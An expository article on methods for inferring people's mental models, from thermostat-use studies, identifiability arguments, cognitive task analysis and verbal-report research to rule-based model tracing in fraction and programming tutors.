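# Recovering people's mental models from observed behaviour: methods and limits

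## What a mental model of a task is and what recovering it means

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system or task works, that they use to describe it, explain it and predict what it will do next. Nobody can observe it directly, so psychologists, anthropologists, engineers and designers of teaching software try to reconstruct it from what people do and say. They use the results to train operators, find the misunderstanding behind a pupil's wrong answer, or design controls that people will use as intended. Some interview experts or ask people to think aloud. Others write a computer model of the task and search for the beliefs that would make a person's recorded actions sensible. Researchers have recently begun trying to do the same for AI systems. Recovering a mental model is difficult because behaviour depends on what people want and how they make decisions, as well as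 on what they believe.

### Two theories of the thermostat

*Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) describes two ways Americans understand their home thermostats. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature, turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting, and turns it off when the room reaches the setting. The furnace runs at one speed, so a higher setting makes it run longer, not heat faster. In the valve theory, the dial controls the flow of heat, much as a tap controls the flow of water. A higher setting then warms the house faster, and the person has to balance the heat coming in against the heat leaking out.

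Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially right. The valve theory is wrong about the mechanism, but it serves the people who hold it fairly well because it correctly predicts that higher settings burn more fuel. The husband of one of Kempton's informants used the feedback theory to conclude, wrongly, that turning the heat down saves nothing because the furnace has to warm everything up again afterwards. So a researcher cannot infer that people hold the wrong theory just because they run their heating badly.

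Kempton's evidence came from two separate groups of people. A Princeton University energy project had automatically logged the thermostat setting every hour for two years in 26 identical New Jersey townhouses, and Kempton examined two of these homes. In one, over three winter days in 1976, the residents changed the setting at about 8 a.m., at noon and between 5 and 8 p.m., when people get up, come home or eat. At other periods they left it alone for days. In the other home, somebody moved the dial at least hourly whenever anyone seemed to be awake, and the settings over the two years ranged from 61 to 85 °F (16 to 29 °C). Kempton linked the first pattern to the feedback theory and the second to the valve theory.

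The theories came from interviews in Michigan, which included general interviews about energy with 30 households and eight more focused interviews, with 12 people, about comfort and thermostats. Nobody interviewed the New Jersey families, so the claim that the frequently adjusted thermostat belonged to someone who held the valve theory is a hypothesis, and Kempton presents it as one. In a footnote, he acknowledges that a family arguing over the right temperature could produce the same record.

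The informant who expressed the valve theory most clearly was a well-educated man in his thirties whom Kempton calls Bill. Bill compared the thermostat to a gas pedal, because pushing it further makes the system put out more power. In a cold house he might turn the dial up high to get a lot of warm air quickly, then turn it down after a while. But he also had what he called a "Calvinist or Puritan feeling" that this was sinful, and that he ought to choose the setting he would eventually find comfortable and put up with the cold until then. When he followed that feeling, he used the thermostat just as a believer in the feedback theory would, so a record of his settings could not have shown which theory he held.

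The number of people who think like Bill is uncertain. Kempton estimated, on little evidence, that 25 to 50% of Americans use at least part of the valve theory. Two of the 12 Michigan informants gave the theory in full, and at least three more gave part of it. In a Welsh survey of residents in 38 houses, 62% said that turning the thermostat all the way up would warm a cold house faster. Among 43 students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the share who would turn it up for that reason ranged from 24 to 46%, depending on which questions they had answered beforehand.

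### Reading beliefs from the dial alone

Aragon, James and Gauthier (2022) tried to test Kempton's account on a larger scale in *Revisiting Home Heat Control Theories through a UK Care Home Field Trial*. They used settings from smart radiator valves in 47 care-home flats over about a year, with a gap of some months when the communication system failed, and grouped the flats by how often residents changed the temperature. The low group contained 24.5% of flats, the medium group 49% and the high group 26.5%. The median number of changes in the living rooms was 2, 13 and 167 respectively.

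Aragon and colleagues judged that the low group had moved the dial too rarely for them to infer a mental model. Those residents may have been content or unable to reach the valve. The medium group seemed to them to hold the feedback theory. The high group switched between the lowest and highest settings almost daily. The researchers preferred to explain this as a possible habit, though it also fits the valve theory. Until early 2019 the flats had manual valves that could only be open or closed, and these residents may have kept using the new ones the same way.

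Records of this kind establish how people use a device, and that many use it differently from how its designers intended, but they are much weaker evidence of what people believe. The proportions depend heavily on the method, because the researchers drew the boundaries at the lower and upper quantiles of the distribution, which would put about half of any population in the middle. The 49% is therefore not a measure of how many residents understood their heating.

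The same behaviour can also be derived from competing theories. Aragon and colleagues counted the medium group's more frequent valve adjustments in cold weather as evidence for the feedback theory, on the grounds that people who hold it touch the control only when they want a different temperature. Kempton had derived the same habit from the valve theory. If the dial sets a flow of heat, more must flow on a colder day to keep the room as it was, whereas someone who trusts the device to hold a temperature has no obvious reason to touch it. Both derivations seem reasonable, so we cannot tell from the settings which theory people hold.

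Unlike both of these, an earlier study collected records and interviews from the same people. Kempton, Feuermann and McGarity (1987), in *Air Conditioner User Behavior in a Master-Metered Apartment Building*, monitored 13 air conditioners in eight New Jersey apartments and talked to the residents. Most switched their units on and off by hand and ignored the thermostat. Their records were similar, but their reasons varied widely. One woman had arthritis and had sat in air conditioning all day at work. Some residents were afraid of blowing a fuse. Some had left the thermostat knob alone because the building's manager told them to. One man understood thermostats and said he would like one on his air conditioner, not knowing that it already had one. Only one apartment had a consistently thermostatic record, and even its resident reported always turning the knob nearly to the coldest setting because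 the machine ran poorly anyway.

Kempton, Feuermann and McGarity (1992), in *'I Always Turn It On Super'*, report that they first took the manual switching as a sign that users needed educating, but later attributed it to controls that did not fit users' needs. Interviews can also be inconclusive. Revell and Stanton (2014), in *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, could recognise the feedback theory in British householders' accounts of their thermostats but found the other theories ambiguous. People who share a theory may still behave differently. Revell, in a doctoral thesis on home heating, followed three households that all held the feedback theory but ran their heating differently, apparently because they had different ideas of how the rest of the system worked.

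### Mental models and knowledge

So far, "mental model" has meant roughly what a person thinks the thermostat does. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, found that researchers used the term constantly and seldom defined it. They define mental models by their function, as the mechanisms with which people generate descriptions of a system's purpose and form, explanations of how it works and what state it is in, and predictions of its future states. This definition covers remembered facts as well as mental calculation, so a person can have a mental model without running anything like a simulation.

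Rouse and Morris worried that saying people have mental models might be no different from saying they know things, and that researchers across a whole field would end up concluding that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks." They admitted that their definition did not remove this problem, and even that the concept may be of marginal value. But they claimed that it picks out particular kinds of knowledge by how they are used, which is enough to make an inquiry possible.

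After surveying many conflicting definitions, Doyle and Ford (1997), in *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research*, proposed a narrower one. They used "knowledge" where nothing is assumed about how the information is organised, and reserved "mental model" for a structure whose parts are related in the way the person thinks the parts of the system are. A single belief that more of one thing causes more of another would not qualify. They also required that the person be able to access the model by introspection. This condition is a problem for anyone who works from behaviour, since a method that infers beliefs from actions cannot check whether the person is aware of them. The functional definition is more useful here, but Doyle and Ford's point about organisation still matters, because Bill's beliefs about dials formed a connected account from which he could work out what to do in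 a cold house.

### From model to behaviour, and back

If we knew everything about a person, we could describe how their mental model produces behaviour. Let *s* be the situation, *a* an action and *s′* the situation that follows. The description has four components.

- The transition model, *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), gives the probability, as the person sees it, of each next situation after an action. Take a room at 60 °F. On the feedback theory, *T* is the same for the next few minutes whether one sets the dial to 68 or to 85, because the furnace runs at its one speed either way. On the valve theory, 85 makes a warmer room more likely.
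- The reward, *R*(*s*, *a*), is a number for how much the person values an outcome, including such things as the discomfort of a cold room or the guilt of wasting fuel. A goal is a simple case.
- The planning method, *g*, is the way the person gets from beliefs and values to a choice. It might be a careful comparison of consequences several hours ahead, a glance at the next few minutes, or plain habit.
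- The noise, *ε*, covers slips, distraction and whatever else makes a person act differently in the same situation.

Together they yield a policy, the rule, possibly random, by which the person chooses actions:

(*T*, *R*, *g*, *ε*) → *π*(*a* | *s*)

Recovering a mental model means inferring *T* from a record of situations and actions. The researcher sees samples from *π* and has to explain them with four unknowns, so different combinations can fit the same behaviour. Bill has a valve-type *T* and an *R* that penalises waste. On days when he is scrupulous about waste, his *π* is the same as that of someone with a feedback-type *T* and no such scruples. The size of the penalty needed to offset a given belief can be calculated. In the care home, the behaviour could be explained by either a mistaken *T* or a *g* that consists of old habit.

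This is still incomplete, because *s* is the situation as the person perceives it. Rouse and Morris discuss three experiments on how people predict the next values of a fluctuating series. In all three, people gave the wrong weights to past values, and the experimenters concluded that the participants had imperfect models. But the experimenters had assumed that participants read the past values off the display more or less correctly. If participants were instead watching other cues, such as how often the line changed direction, their models may have been as good as those cues allowed.

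A complete hypothesis *θ* about a person specifies all four ingredients. Two hypotheses *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are observationally equivalent for a given kind of data if they assign the same probability to every possible record of that kind. More data of that kind will never be evidence for one over the other.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, under stated assumptions. Equivalently, any two observationally equivalent hypotheses that the assumptions permit must agree about that quantity. Sometimes only part of a hypothesis, such as the reward, is identifiable. The conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions. If a researcher assumes that everybody cares only about comfort and plans competently, then Bill's settings on a scrupulous evening count against the valve theory, and the researcher will be fairly confident in the wrong answer.

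A quantity is estimable in practice if it is identifiable and the available data can determine it precisely enough to be useful. The data from the low group in the care home don't meet this standard under any assumptions, because two movements of a dial in a year rule out almost nothing. More records might solve that problem, but they would not resolve observational equivalence, which requires a different kind of data or an extra assumption that the researcher has independent reason to believe.

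### Three grades of success

When a researcher reports having recovered someone's mental model, the claim can be more or less ambitious.

In the modest version, recovering a mental model means building a reconstruction that predicts what the person will do in the same task. For the high group in the care home, a timetable of turning the heating up in the morning or afternoon and down at the end of the day would predict much of their behaviour, though it contains no beliefs about radiators. Rouse and Morris describe a more sophisticated case from research on manual control, the study of how people steer vehicles and track moving targets. The engineer assumes some form for the operator's mental model, calculates how accurately such an operator would perform, and adjusts the parameters until the calculated error is close to the measured one. A good fit justifies using the assumed model to predict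 that error. It does not show that the operator has that model, because if the operator's model can be imperfect, there are infinitely many possible models and several may fit. Rouse and Morris add that researchers fairly often treat a good fit as evidence of the operator's actual model.

Predicting behaviour in a changed task is harder, because errors that cancelled out before may no longer do so. Suppose Bill's heat came free from a nearby factory that would otherwise throw it away. If this removed his scruple, he should turn the dial right up in a cold house, while a believer in the feedback theory would still have no reason to. Making the heat free would be an intervention, a deliberate change to a task or its stakes made to see how behaviour responds. Interventions can separate hypotheses that are equivalent in the original task, but they have to change the right thing. In the air-conditioner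 study, the residents paid nothing for electricity, yet many still felt that heavy use was wanton. One said that the habit came from years of paying the bills at home. Kempton and colleagues had chosen the building partly because, if the residents had been paying, the researchers might have dismissed such talk as a rationalisation for saving money.

The most ambitious claim is that the reconstruction matches the form the model takes in the person's head. Rouse and Morris cite a study of air traffic controllers who thought of their task in terms of the separations between aircraft rather than their positions. Anyone who knows all the positions can work out the separations, so a controller who thinks in positions might issue the same instructions as one who thinks in separations. Rouse and Morris doubt that anyone will fully capture a mental model in this sense, partly because it probably has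 no single fixed form and partly because probing may alter it. Bill, for example, worked out a partial feedback theory under questioning, to explain why his parents' furnace went on and off by itself at night. Seven months later he told Kempton, "I didn't have the feedback theory until your questioning forced it upon me." He had since forgotten the theory and thought he had probably gone back to using the thermostat in the old way.

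For many purposes the form hardly matters. A utility forecasting demand needs only the first grade of success, while a designer about to replace the controls needs the second. Rouse and Morris advise giving up the search for the "true" model in favour of research that helps with design and training.

### Which method suits which task

Rouse and Morris compared research fields along two dimensions. The first is discretion, the extent to which people choose their behaviour rather than having the task dictate it. The second is whether people manipulate the model explicitly, meaning that they are aware of doing so. The comparison led them to two generalisations, which they offer as reasonable rather than proven.

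Inference from behaviour tends to be more accurate when the task leaves people little discretion. Someone who must keep a vehicle on a narrow course has to adapt to how the vehicle responds or fail, so an engineer who has analysed the vehicle already knows much of what the driver's model must contain. The behaviour itself therefore accounts for only part of the accuracy, and the rest comes from analysing the task and assuming that the person has adapted to it. Analysing a thermostat doesn't help in this way, because people can set it high or low, often or never, and still keep their house tolerably warm.

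Verbal methods, such as interviews and thinking aloud, tend to do better where people consciously manipulate the model, as they do when they solve a physics problem or assemble a device from instructions. Talking is then almost a natural part of the task. But a person may be well aware of using a model that is a picture and still find it hard to put into words, and how far to trust what people report is a separate question. The way the question is asked also matters. Bill told Kempton he could not give a technical description of the thermostat, but when Kempton asked how it worked in relation to what Bill did with it, he immediately explained the whole valve theory.

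Mental models are hardest to recover for value judgements, which involve much discretion and little awareness of how one reaches them. Rouse and Morris think research on these judgements can show at most which considerations people take into account, not how they combine them. They also noticed that engineers were automating the parts of a job that the task dictates and leaving people the parts that call for choice, where behaviour is least informative about the model behind it.

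## Asking experts: cognitive task analysis and thinking aloud

Much skilled work consists of noticing something, ruling something out or deciding to wait, none of which an observer can see. A nurse who correctly judges that a premature baby is well may behave exactly like one who misses the first signs of an infection. The two nurses differ in what they perceived and what they expected to happen next, and the obvious way to find out is to ask them.

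Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for drawing out the knowledge and decisions behind skilled work. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, traces the term to the 1970s, when technology was taking over physical, repetitive tasks and leaving people with those that required more thought. Older task analysis mainly recorded workers' visible actions, which were becoming a smaller part of what made them good at their jobs. Researchers have since described more than 100 cognitive task analysis methods.

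Experts cannot always explain how they do something when first asked. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they did it, as one might expect if they were not, in Rouse and Morris's terms, consciously manipulating a model. But when the researchers asked about particular babies, the nurses described a range of cues and patterns. Some of these had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers later confirmed the cues with nurses at a different hospital and used them to train new staff.

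### Four passes through one incident

The interviewers used the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s, partly by interviewing fire commanders. The interview covers one past incident, usually a difficult one, rather than the job in general. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, argued that expertise often shows only in non-routine cases, since most doctors can make a routine diagnosis. They also thought a catalogue of facts and rules would miss much of what experts know. They wanted to elicit, among other things, the expert's mental model of the domain, including what happens when one changes variables. This is close to the transition model of the previous section.

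*Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) describes the interview as four passes over the same incident. In the first pass, the expert picks an incident in which they made the decisions themselves and affected the outcome, then tells the story from start to finish with as little interruption as possible. The interviewer then asks whether anything relevant happened before or after the events described.

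In the second pass, the interviewer tells the story back and invites corrections. Together, the interviewer and the expert draw up a timeline and mark the turning points. In a study of indecision among emergency commanders, the interviewer asked the commanders to imagine a Hollywood film about the incident and pick out the scenes it would need.

In the third pass, the interviewer goes through the story again and stops at each turning point to ask more detailed questions, called probes. What were you looking at? What did you think would follow from your choice? Did you have competing goals? Did you consider doing anything else, and if so, why didn't you do it? The interviewer prepares these questions beforehand but can leave some out or add others.

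In the last pass, the interviewer asks "what if" questions. In a study of disputed referrals to intensive care, interviewers asked hospital consultants how a novice might have handled the case, what they themselves would do differently with hindsight, and what advice they would give someone facing a similar one.

The probes separate things that a record of actions mixes together. Questions about what the expert noticed concern the situation as they perceived it, questions about consequences concern the transition model, and questions about goals concern the reward. Questions about rejected options can help identify the planning method. The "what if" questions are an easier substitute for an intervention, because the expert predicts their own behaviour in a changed task and nobody has to change the task. But the prediction may be wrong. Rouse and Morris cite research on process-control operators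 whose accounts of what they would do, or perhaps thought they should do, differed from what they did.

Experts' answers sometimes contradict what the interviewer expects. When Klein and colleagues began studying fire commanders, they assumed that a commander would compare two options. Kahneman and Klein report that the commanders usually thought of only one. They imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they foresaw a problem, and moved on to another only if they could not make it work. This would be hard to discover by watching, since a commander who has weighed five plans may give the same order as one who has thought of only one.

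### From interviews to rules

Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the method to study how 19 nurses recognise necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease that kills part of the intestine in premature babies. The early signs are subtle, and each is likely to appear at some point in a baby's stay for harmless reasons. The interviewers asked each nurse for a case in which the nurse had correctly suspected the disease. They then asked for a case in which the suspicion was wrong and one in which the nurse had missed the disease or mistaken it for something else.

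Militello divided the stories at the 117 points where the nurse's assessment changed. Coders recorded the cues, the nurse's level of concern and the nurse's actions at each point. Two coders working independently on a sample agreed well about the cues, with a kappa of 0.81 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was only 0.50 for the nurses' actions, which one might expect to be easier to code.

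A growing girth came up at 29% of the points where nurses were least concerned, about 45% of those at the two middle levels of concern, and 19% of those where they were most concerned. Militello classed it as an early sign, along with partly digested milk left in the stomach, and classed a hard or discoloured abdomen as a late sign. Nursing textbooks of the time often listed the signs without separating early from late.

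The result was close to a set of rules. An experienced nurse who sees one or two early bowel signs becomes mildly suspicious and starts looking for others. If two or more occur together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, the nurse will usually tell a doctor or the nurse in charge, who may stop the baby's feeds. If any late sign appears, the nurse calls the doctor at once.

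These rules summarise what many nurses said, so an individual nurse may not think in exactly this way. Militello was surprised to find few differences between the 14 highly experienced nurses and the five less experienced ones. The second group may not have been inexperienced enough, since all of them had been nursing for at least two years. But the method may also have hidden a difference. All the nurses were describing cases whose outcomes they knew, and hindsight can make early signs seem clearer than they were. A less experienced nurse who was confused at the time might therefore give much the same account as an expert who wasn't. The questions about mistaken and missed cases help with this problem, though the nurses knew how those cases had ended too.

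### What experts leave out

Trained analysts need about 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise through interviews of this kind, according to earlier research cited in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008). Asking experts to describe what they do would be much quicker, so Sullivan and colleagues tested how complete such descriptions are.

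Researchers filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching colonoscopy to junior doctors and told them to think out loud, describing the steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible. Afterwards the surgeons went over the procedure from memory, adding anything they thought they had missed, and then answered structured questions about it. From these interviews the researchers made a checklist of 26 essential steps and another of decision points, whose number they report as both 14 and 16.

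All three surgeons were known in their department as outstanding teachers. While teaching, the most thorough one mentioned 61% of the steps, explained how to do 50% and described 43% of the decisions. The other two mentioned about half the steps, explained how to do fewer than a third, and described 25% and 38% of the decisions.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations of experts* (2014), a later study at the same university, examined the teaching of cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers again filmed three experts teaching, but this time they compared the teaching with a list of 46 steps that drew on task-analysis interviews with three other surgeons. On average, the experts left out 71% of the clinical knowledge steps (10 of 14), 51% of the action steps (14 of 27) and 73% of the decision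 steps (3.6 of 5). They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time.

The researchers then interviewed the same three experts. Without prompting, the experts described 44% of the steps on average, slightly more than the roughly 40% they had covered while teaching. With prompting, they described 66%. Questions therefore helped considerably more than a second opportunity to describe the operation, though the experts still left out about a third of the steps.

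The researchers called their list a "gold standard", but they made it by interviewing experts, which is the method under test. If surgeons in general overlook some step when they talk, it will not be on the list, and the omission rates will be too low. Surgeons may also do the operation in different ways, in which case an expert who never performs a listed step will count as having forgotten it. A list made from recordings of many operations would be a more independent check on the actions, but little help with the decisions. The problem is worse in the colonoscopy study, because its checklists came from the same three surgeons. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledged that other experts might have given different results.

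*Identifying the Cognitive Demands on Experts' Decision Making in Liver Transplantation* (Morozova, Martindale and Currie, 2017) reports a similar result from a 2012 study by Clark and colleagues, which compared three ways of getting surgeons to describe a complex procedure. Surgeons who recalled it freely left out almost 70% of what a novice would need, and task-analysis interviews captured more of the actions and decisions. These studies are good evidence that a teacher's unaided description is incomplete, but they included too few surgeons for the exact percentages to be reliable.

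The usual explanation is that practice makes a skill automatic. Sullivan and colleagues write that experts have "literally lost access" to the decisions they make while performing it. This seems too strong, because the experts supplied some of the missing steps when asked. The question may have reminded them of something they knew, or they may have worked out on the spot what a surgeon in that position must be doing, much as Bill, in Kempton's study, worked out a partial theory of his parents' furnace. The difference doesn't matter for a teaching manual, but it matters for recovering a mental model, because reasoning worked out on the spot may have played no part in the operation.

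Interviews also miss occasions when expertise prevents a problem. Morozova and colleagues interviewed four transplant surgeons in Edinburgh, who described some very specific strategies. For instance, a surgeon who trusts both the colleague retrieving the donor liver and the quality of the organ may begin operating before the liver arrives, to shorten the time it spends without a blood supply. But the surgeons found it hard to recall particular cases in which their skill had prevented a complication, because such cases had not been memorable.

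### Recordings and simulations

Cued recall is one way to rely less on memory. The researcher films a person at work, plays the film back to them, and stops it to ask what they were noticing or thinking at that moment. The film records what the person did and in what order, so the researcher can compare each report with the action it is meant to explain, and can ask about actions the person never mentioned. Sullivan and colleagues did something similar, reviewing videotapes of the colonoscopies as part of their interviews.

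A film cannot show what the person was thinking, though, and someone watching their own performance can guess at their reasons as any other viewer can. The film may also show them things they did not notice at the time. One could test for guessing by asking a second expert to comment on the same film. If the second expert gives the same reasons, the first may also have inferred them from the film, although the two experts might simply think alike.

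Another approach is to give every expert the same incident. Militello helped develop a streamlined set of methods called applied cognitive task analysis, which includes a simulation interview. The expert works through a scenario, on paper or in a simulator, and then answers questions about the main events and decisions. Morozova and colleagues prepared a scenario for the transplant surgeons but had too little time with them to use it with them all. They also noted that it is hard to know how much detail to include, since a surgeon's choice may depend on who else is in the room.

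*Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation* (Militello, Salwei and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 102 anaesthesiologists at several sites. They worked through four realistic simulated emergencies and were interviewed after each. To make the interviews comparable, the researchers had to standardise the questions, train interviewers from different backgrounds, and overcome social norms that made it harder to probe.

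In a preliminary analysis of 64 transcripts, the decision processes that people described varied with the challenges of the emergency. Anaesthesiologists also differed in how they interpreted and managed the same case. The usual retrospective interview cannot establish such individual differences, since two nurses' accounts may differ because they are describing different babies. Differences between doctors who faced the same simulated patient are more likely to come from the doctors, though they may reflect how the doctors talk about their work as well as how they think.

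### Can people report how they think?

All these methods assume that people can say something true about their own thinking, which psychologists have debated since the 1970s. The best-known case against this assumption is *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 article by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings, and almost all denied that position could have affected their choice.

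Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. They argued that when people explain a choice, they draw on general ideas about what would plausibly cause it. On this view, an explanation may well be correct, but only because the plausible cause happens to be the real one. AI systems' explanations of themselves raise the same worry.

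Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the reliability of verbal reports depends on what people are asked and when. While people work on a problem, they attend to some information, such as the number they are carrying in a sum. Saying this aloud as it occurs to them may slow them down but should not change how they solve the problem. Asking them to explain their reasons can change it, because they then think about something they would otherwise have ignored. If they are asked afterwards, they may also have forgotten what they were thinking. Many of the failures that Nisbett and Wilson described came from asking people about causes they had never attended to.

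Later evidence supports this distinction. In 2011 Ericsson, Mark Fox and Ryan Best published a meta-analysis of 94 studies comparing people who talked while doing a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did the task, but those asked to describe or explain what they were doing did better than the silent group. So asking for explanations can alter the thinking the researcher is trying to record. By this standard the colonoscopy films were not a proper test of thinking aloud, because the surgeons were also explaining the procedure to a junior doctor.

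Even when thinking aloud doesn't disturb a task, the verbal protocol may contain little of the person's mental model. Rouse and Morris thought protocols reveal what people are thinking about but very little about how they process it. They therefore recommended protocols mainly as a source of hypotheses to test in other ways. They compared automatic skill to compiled software, whose source code is no longer available to the user. Air traffic controllers, for example, had trouble describing their "picture" of the traffic.

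In experiments published in 1984, Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent had people learn to control a simulated system, such as a sugar factory whose output depended on the size of its workforce. Practice made them better at controlling the system but no better at answering questions about how it worked. Telling them the best way to control it improved their answers, but it improved their control only if they also had to talk through what they were doing. An interview with a practised operator of such a system would therefore suggest a much poorer understanding than their performance does. The operator may have a model they can't describe, or may just remember which actions worked in which situations, without any general account of the system.

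Klein accepts much of this criticism. He and Kahneman cite Nisbett and Wilson in saying that researchers cannot expect people to explain their decisions accurately, and they treat cognitive task analysis as a basis for inferring how people decide. The critical decision method fits this more modest aim fairly well, since many of its questions are about what somebody saw or expected at a particular moment. Interviewers also ask for the main reasons behind a decision, and those answers deserve less trust. The nurses' cues are somewhat more convincing because a few of them contradicted the signs of infection in adults. The nurses are very unlikely to have worked these out from general medical knowledge, but they could have learned them from colleagues without using them in their own decisions.

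### What counts as evidence that it worked

Militello defends the reliability of the interviews by citing research in which people described an incident the same way three and five months after first recounting it. This counts against the idea that they invent the details afresh each time, but they might be repeating a story that became fixed when they first told it, whether or not it was right.

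An independent sample of nurses also judged the findings of one set of critical decision interviews to be accurate, useful and specific. Militello tested the streamlined methods with 23 psychology graduate students who had no experience of cognitive task analysis. After a six-hour workshop, the students interviewed firefighters or naval electronic warfare technicians and wrote training materials. Specialists in the two jobs and cognitive psychologists rated the materials, and the results suggested that the students had obtained relevant and accurate information about the thinking involved. This shows that the methods can be learned, but not that the people interviewed think as they described, since members of a profession may share a mistaken account of how they make decisions.

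Brown and colleagues argue that the aim was never to extract an exact record of what happened, and that how far a researcher should regard an account as true depends on their philosophical position. That is reasonable for studying how people make sense of their work, but less helpful for predicting what they will do, because then it matters whether the cues they mention affect their decisions.

An accurate account of someone's reasoning may show that the reasoning is bad. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do, but results from the training school showed that his assessments had negligible validity. A good interviewer could presumably have recovered his reasoning in detail, but the recovered model would have repeated his mistakes about the candidates.

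An interview about a single incident also cannot show how consistent a person is. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. For each clinician, Goldberg calculated the weights on the test's 11 scales that best reproduced the clinician's judgements. When applied to new patients, these formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that human judgement is noisy, while a formula applies the same weights every time. A clinician's sincere description of how they weigh the scales would leave out this noise.

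The most impressive results come from training. Brown and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Tofel-Grehl and Feldon of 20 studies of training designed using cognitive task analysis. The effect was large, with trainees scoring on average about 0.87 standard deviations higher than comparison groups (Hedges' g = 0.871). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee would do better than about 81% of the comparison group. Militello also reports that training based on cognitive task analysis interviews at a children's hospital improved both recognition of sepsis and patient outcomes.

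These results are a good reason to use the interviews in training, but they are weaker evidence about experts' mental models, because a course can help just by including steps that the old one left out. The cricothyrotomy list drew on several surgeons, and a trainee could benefit from all 46 steps even if no surgeon thought of the operation that way. The interviewers also organise what they hear, which may help a beginner regardless of how the expert organises it. A faithful copy of the expert's model might even be harder to learn from, if it relied on comparisons with hundreds of past patients.

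A more direct test would be to change the cues and see whether the expert's judgement changes. Nurses could assess simulated babies who are alike except that some have a swollen abdomen. If a nurse who says that a swollen abdomen matters is no more worried about the babies who have one, the interview has recovered a belief that the nurse does not use on the job.

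## Matching a learner's steps to rules: model tracing and the diagnosis of bugs

A pupil who gets a sum wrong often can't say what they did, but their written work may reveal it. Since the 1970s, researchers have built software that contains rules for doing a task correctly and incorrectly, and searches for the ones that would have produced what the pupil wrote. They have mostly applied it to arithmetic, algebra, geometry and programming, where the task determines much of what a competent person writes down.

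### A tutor for adding fractions

The software needs a model of the skill that can solve the problems itself. In the Cognitive Tutors, a family of teaching programs from Carnegie Mellon University, the model consists of production rules. These are if-then rules that link a goal and a situation to an action. They come from a theory by the psychologist John Anderson, in which people acquire a skill by learning a large number of such rules through practice. Aleven (2010), in *Rule-Based Cognitive Modeling for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, reports that about 500,000 American students a year were using these programs, and explains how they work with a small demonstration tutor for adding fractions. One of its rules amounts to this:

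> IF one goal is to rewrite fraction *F* with denominator *D*, and the box for the new denominator is empty,
> THEN write *D* in the box and record that this part is finished.

Some rules produce only mental actions. For example, the rule for finding the lowest common denominator works out the number, then sets goals to convert both fractions and add them, but writes nothing on the screen. The program stores these goals in a working memory, together with the numbers in the problem and the current contents of the boxes.

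Model tracing interprets each step a learner takes by finding production rules that would generate it. For the problem 1/6 + 3/8, four rules apply at the start. Three produce a valid common denominator: the lowest one (24), the product of the two denominators (48) or any other common multiple. The fourth represents the common mistake of adding the denominators to get 14. After any of these, the program can fill in the numerator or denominator of either converted fraction.

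Suppose a student types 24 as the denominator of the second fraction. The program applies the lowest-common-denominator rule, then the rule that writes a denominator, starting with the first fraction. The result matches the student's number but not the box it was typed in, so the program undoes the last rule and applies it to the second fraction instead. Now both match, and the search stops. The program marks the step correct and interprets the next step from the new state of the problem. It also credits the student with the skills behind the two rules, and such tutors use this credit to estimate mastery across many problems.

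If a student types 14 instead, no correct rule produces it, but the incorrect rule of adding the denominators does. The program marks the step wrong and shows a message describing the apparent mistake. If a student types 9 as the denominator of the first fraction, the program tries every sequence of rules up to a set length, finds no match, and can only mark the step wrong. The student may just have typed 9 in the wrong box, since it is the correct numerator for the second fraction (3/8 equals 9/24), but the tutor has no rule for that mistake.

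A match can also explain very little about how a student reasoned. The denominators 6 and 8 have infinitely many common multiples, and a rule that picked one at random would almost never pick the student's. Aleven's rule therefore accepts any number the student types that is divisible by both denominators. This lets a student use 624, but the match doesn't show how the student arrived at it.

### When several rules produce the same step

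For 1/6 + 3/8, the lowest common denominator is 24, but the rule that accepts any common multiple will also accept 24. From this answer alone, the program can't distinguish a student who worked out the lowest common denominator from one who found 24 by trial and error. Its search stops at the first match, so the student's credit depends on the order in which it tries its rules. The problem does distinguish finding the lowest common denominator from multiplying the denominators, which gives 48. With 1/2 + 1/3, both methods give 6.

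This ambiguity was a major difficulty for the team that built the early tutors. Anderson, Boyle and colleagues (1986) explain in *Cognitive Modelling and Intelligent Tutoring* that it is worst when students plan or calculate in their heads, because the number of possible paths can grow exponentially with the number of unseen steps.

One solution is to ask the student. In *Cognitive Tutors*, Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995) describe a hypothetical student using their tutor for the programming language LISP. The student is writing a program to list the whole numbers from 1 up to a given number. The program needs one variable to hold the growing list and another to keep count. Nothing the student has typed shows which they mean to set up first, so the tutor displays a menu. The student chooses the counter and sets it to 1, and the tutor can then explain why this counter should not start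 from a fixed number. The researchers had some evidence that such exchanges helped, but students disliked being slowed down. The researchers also recognised, as Ericsson and Simon had argued, that having to report one's thoughts may interfere with solving the problem.

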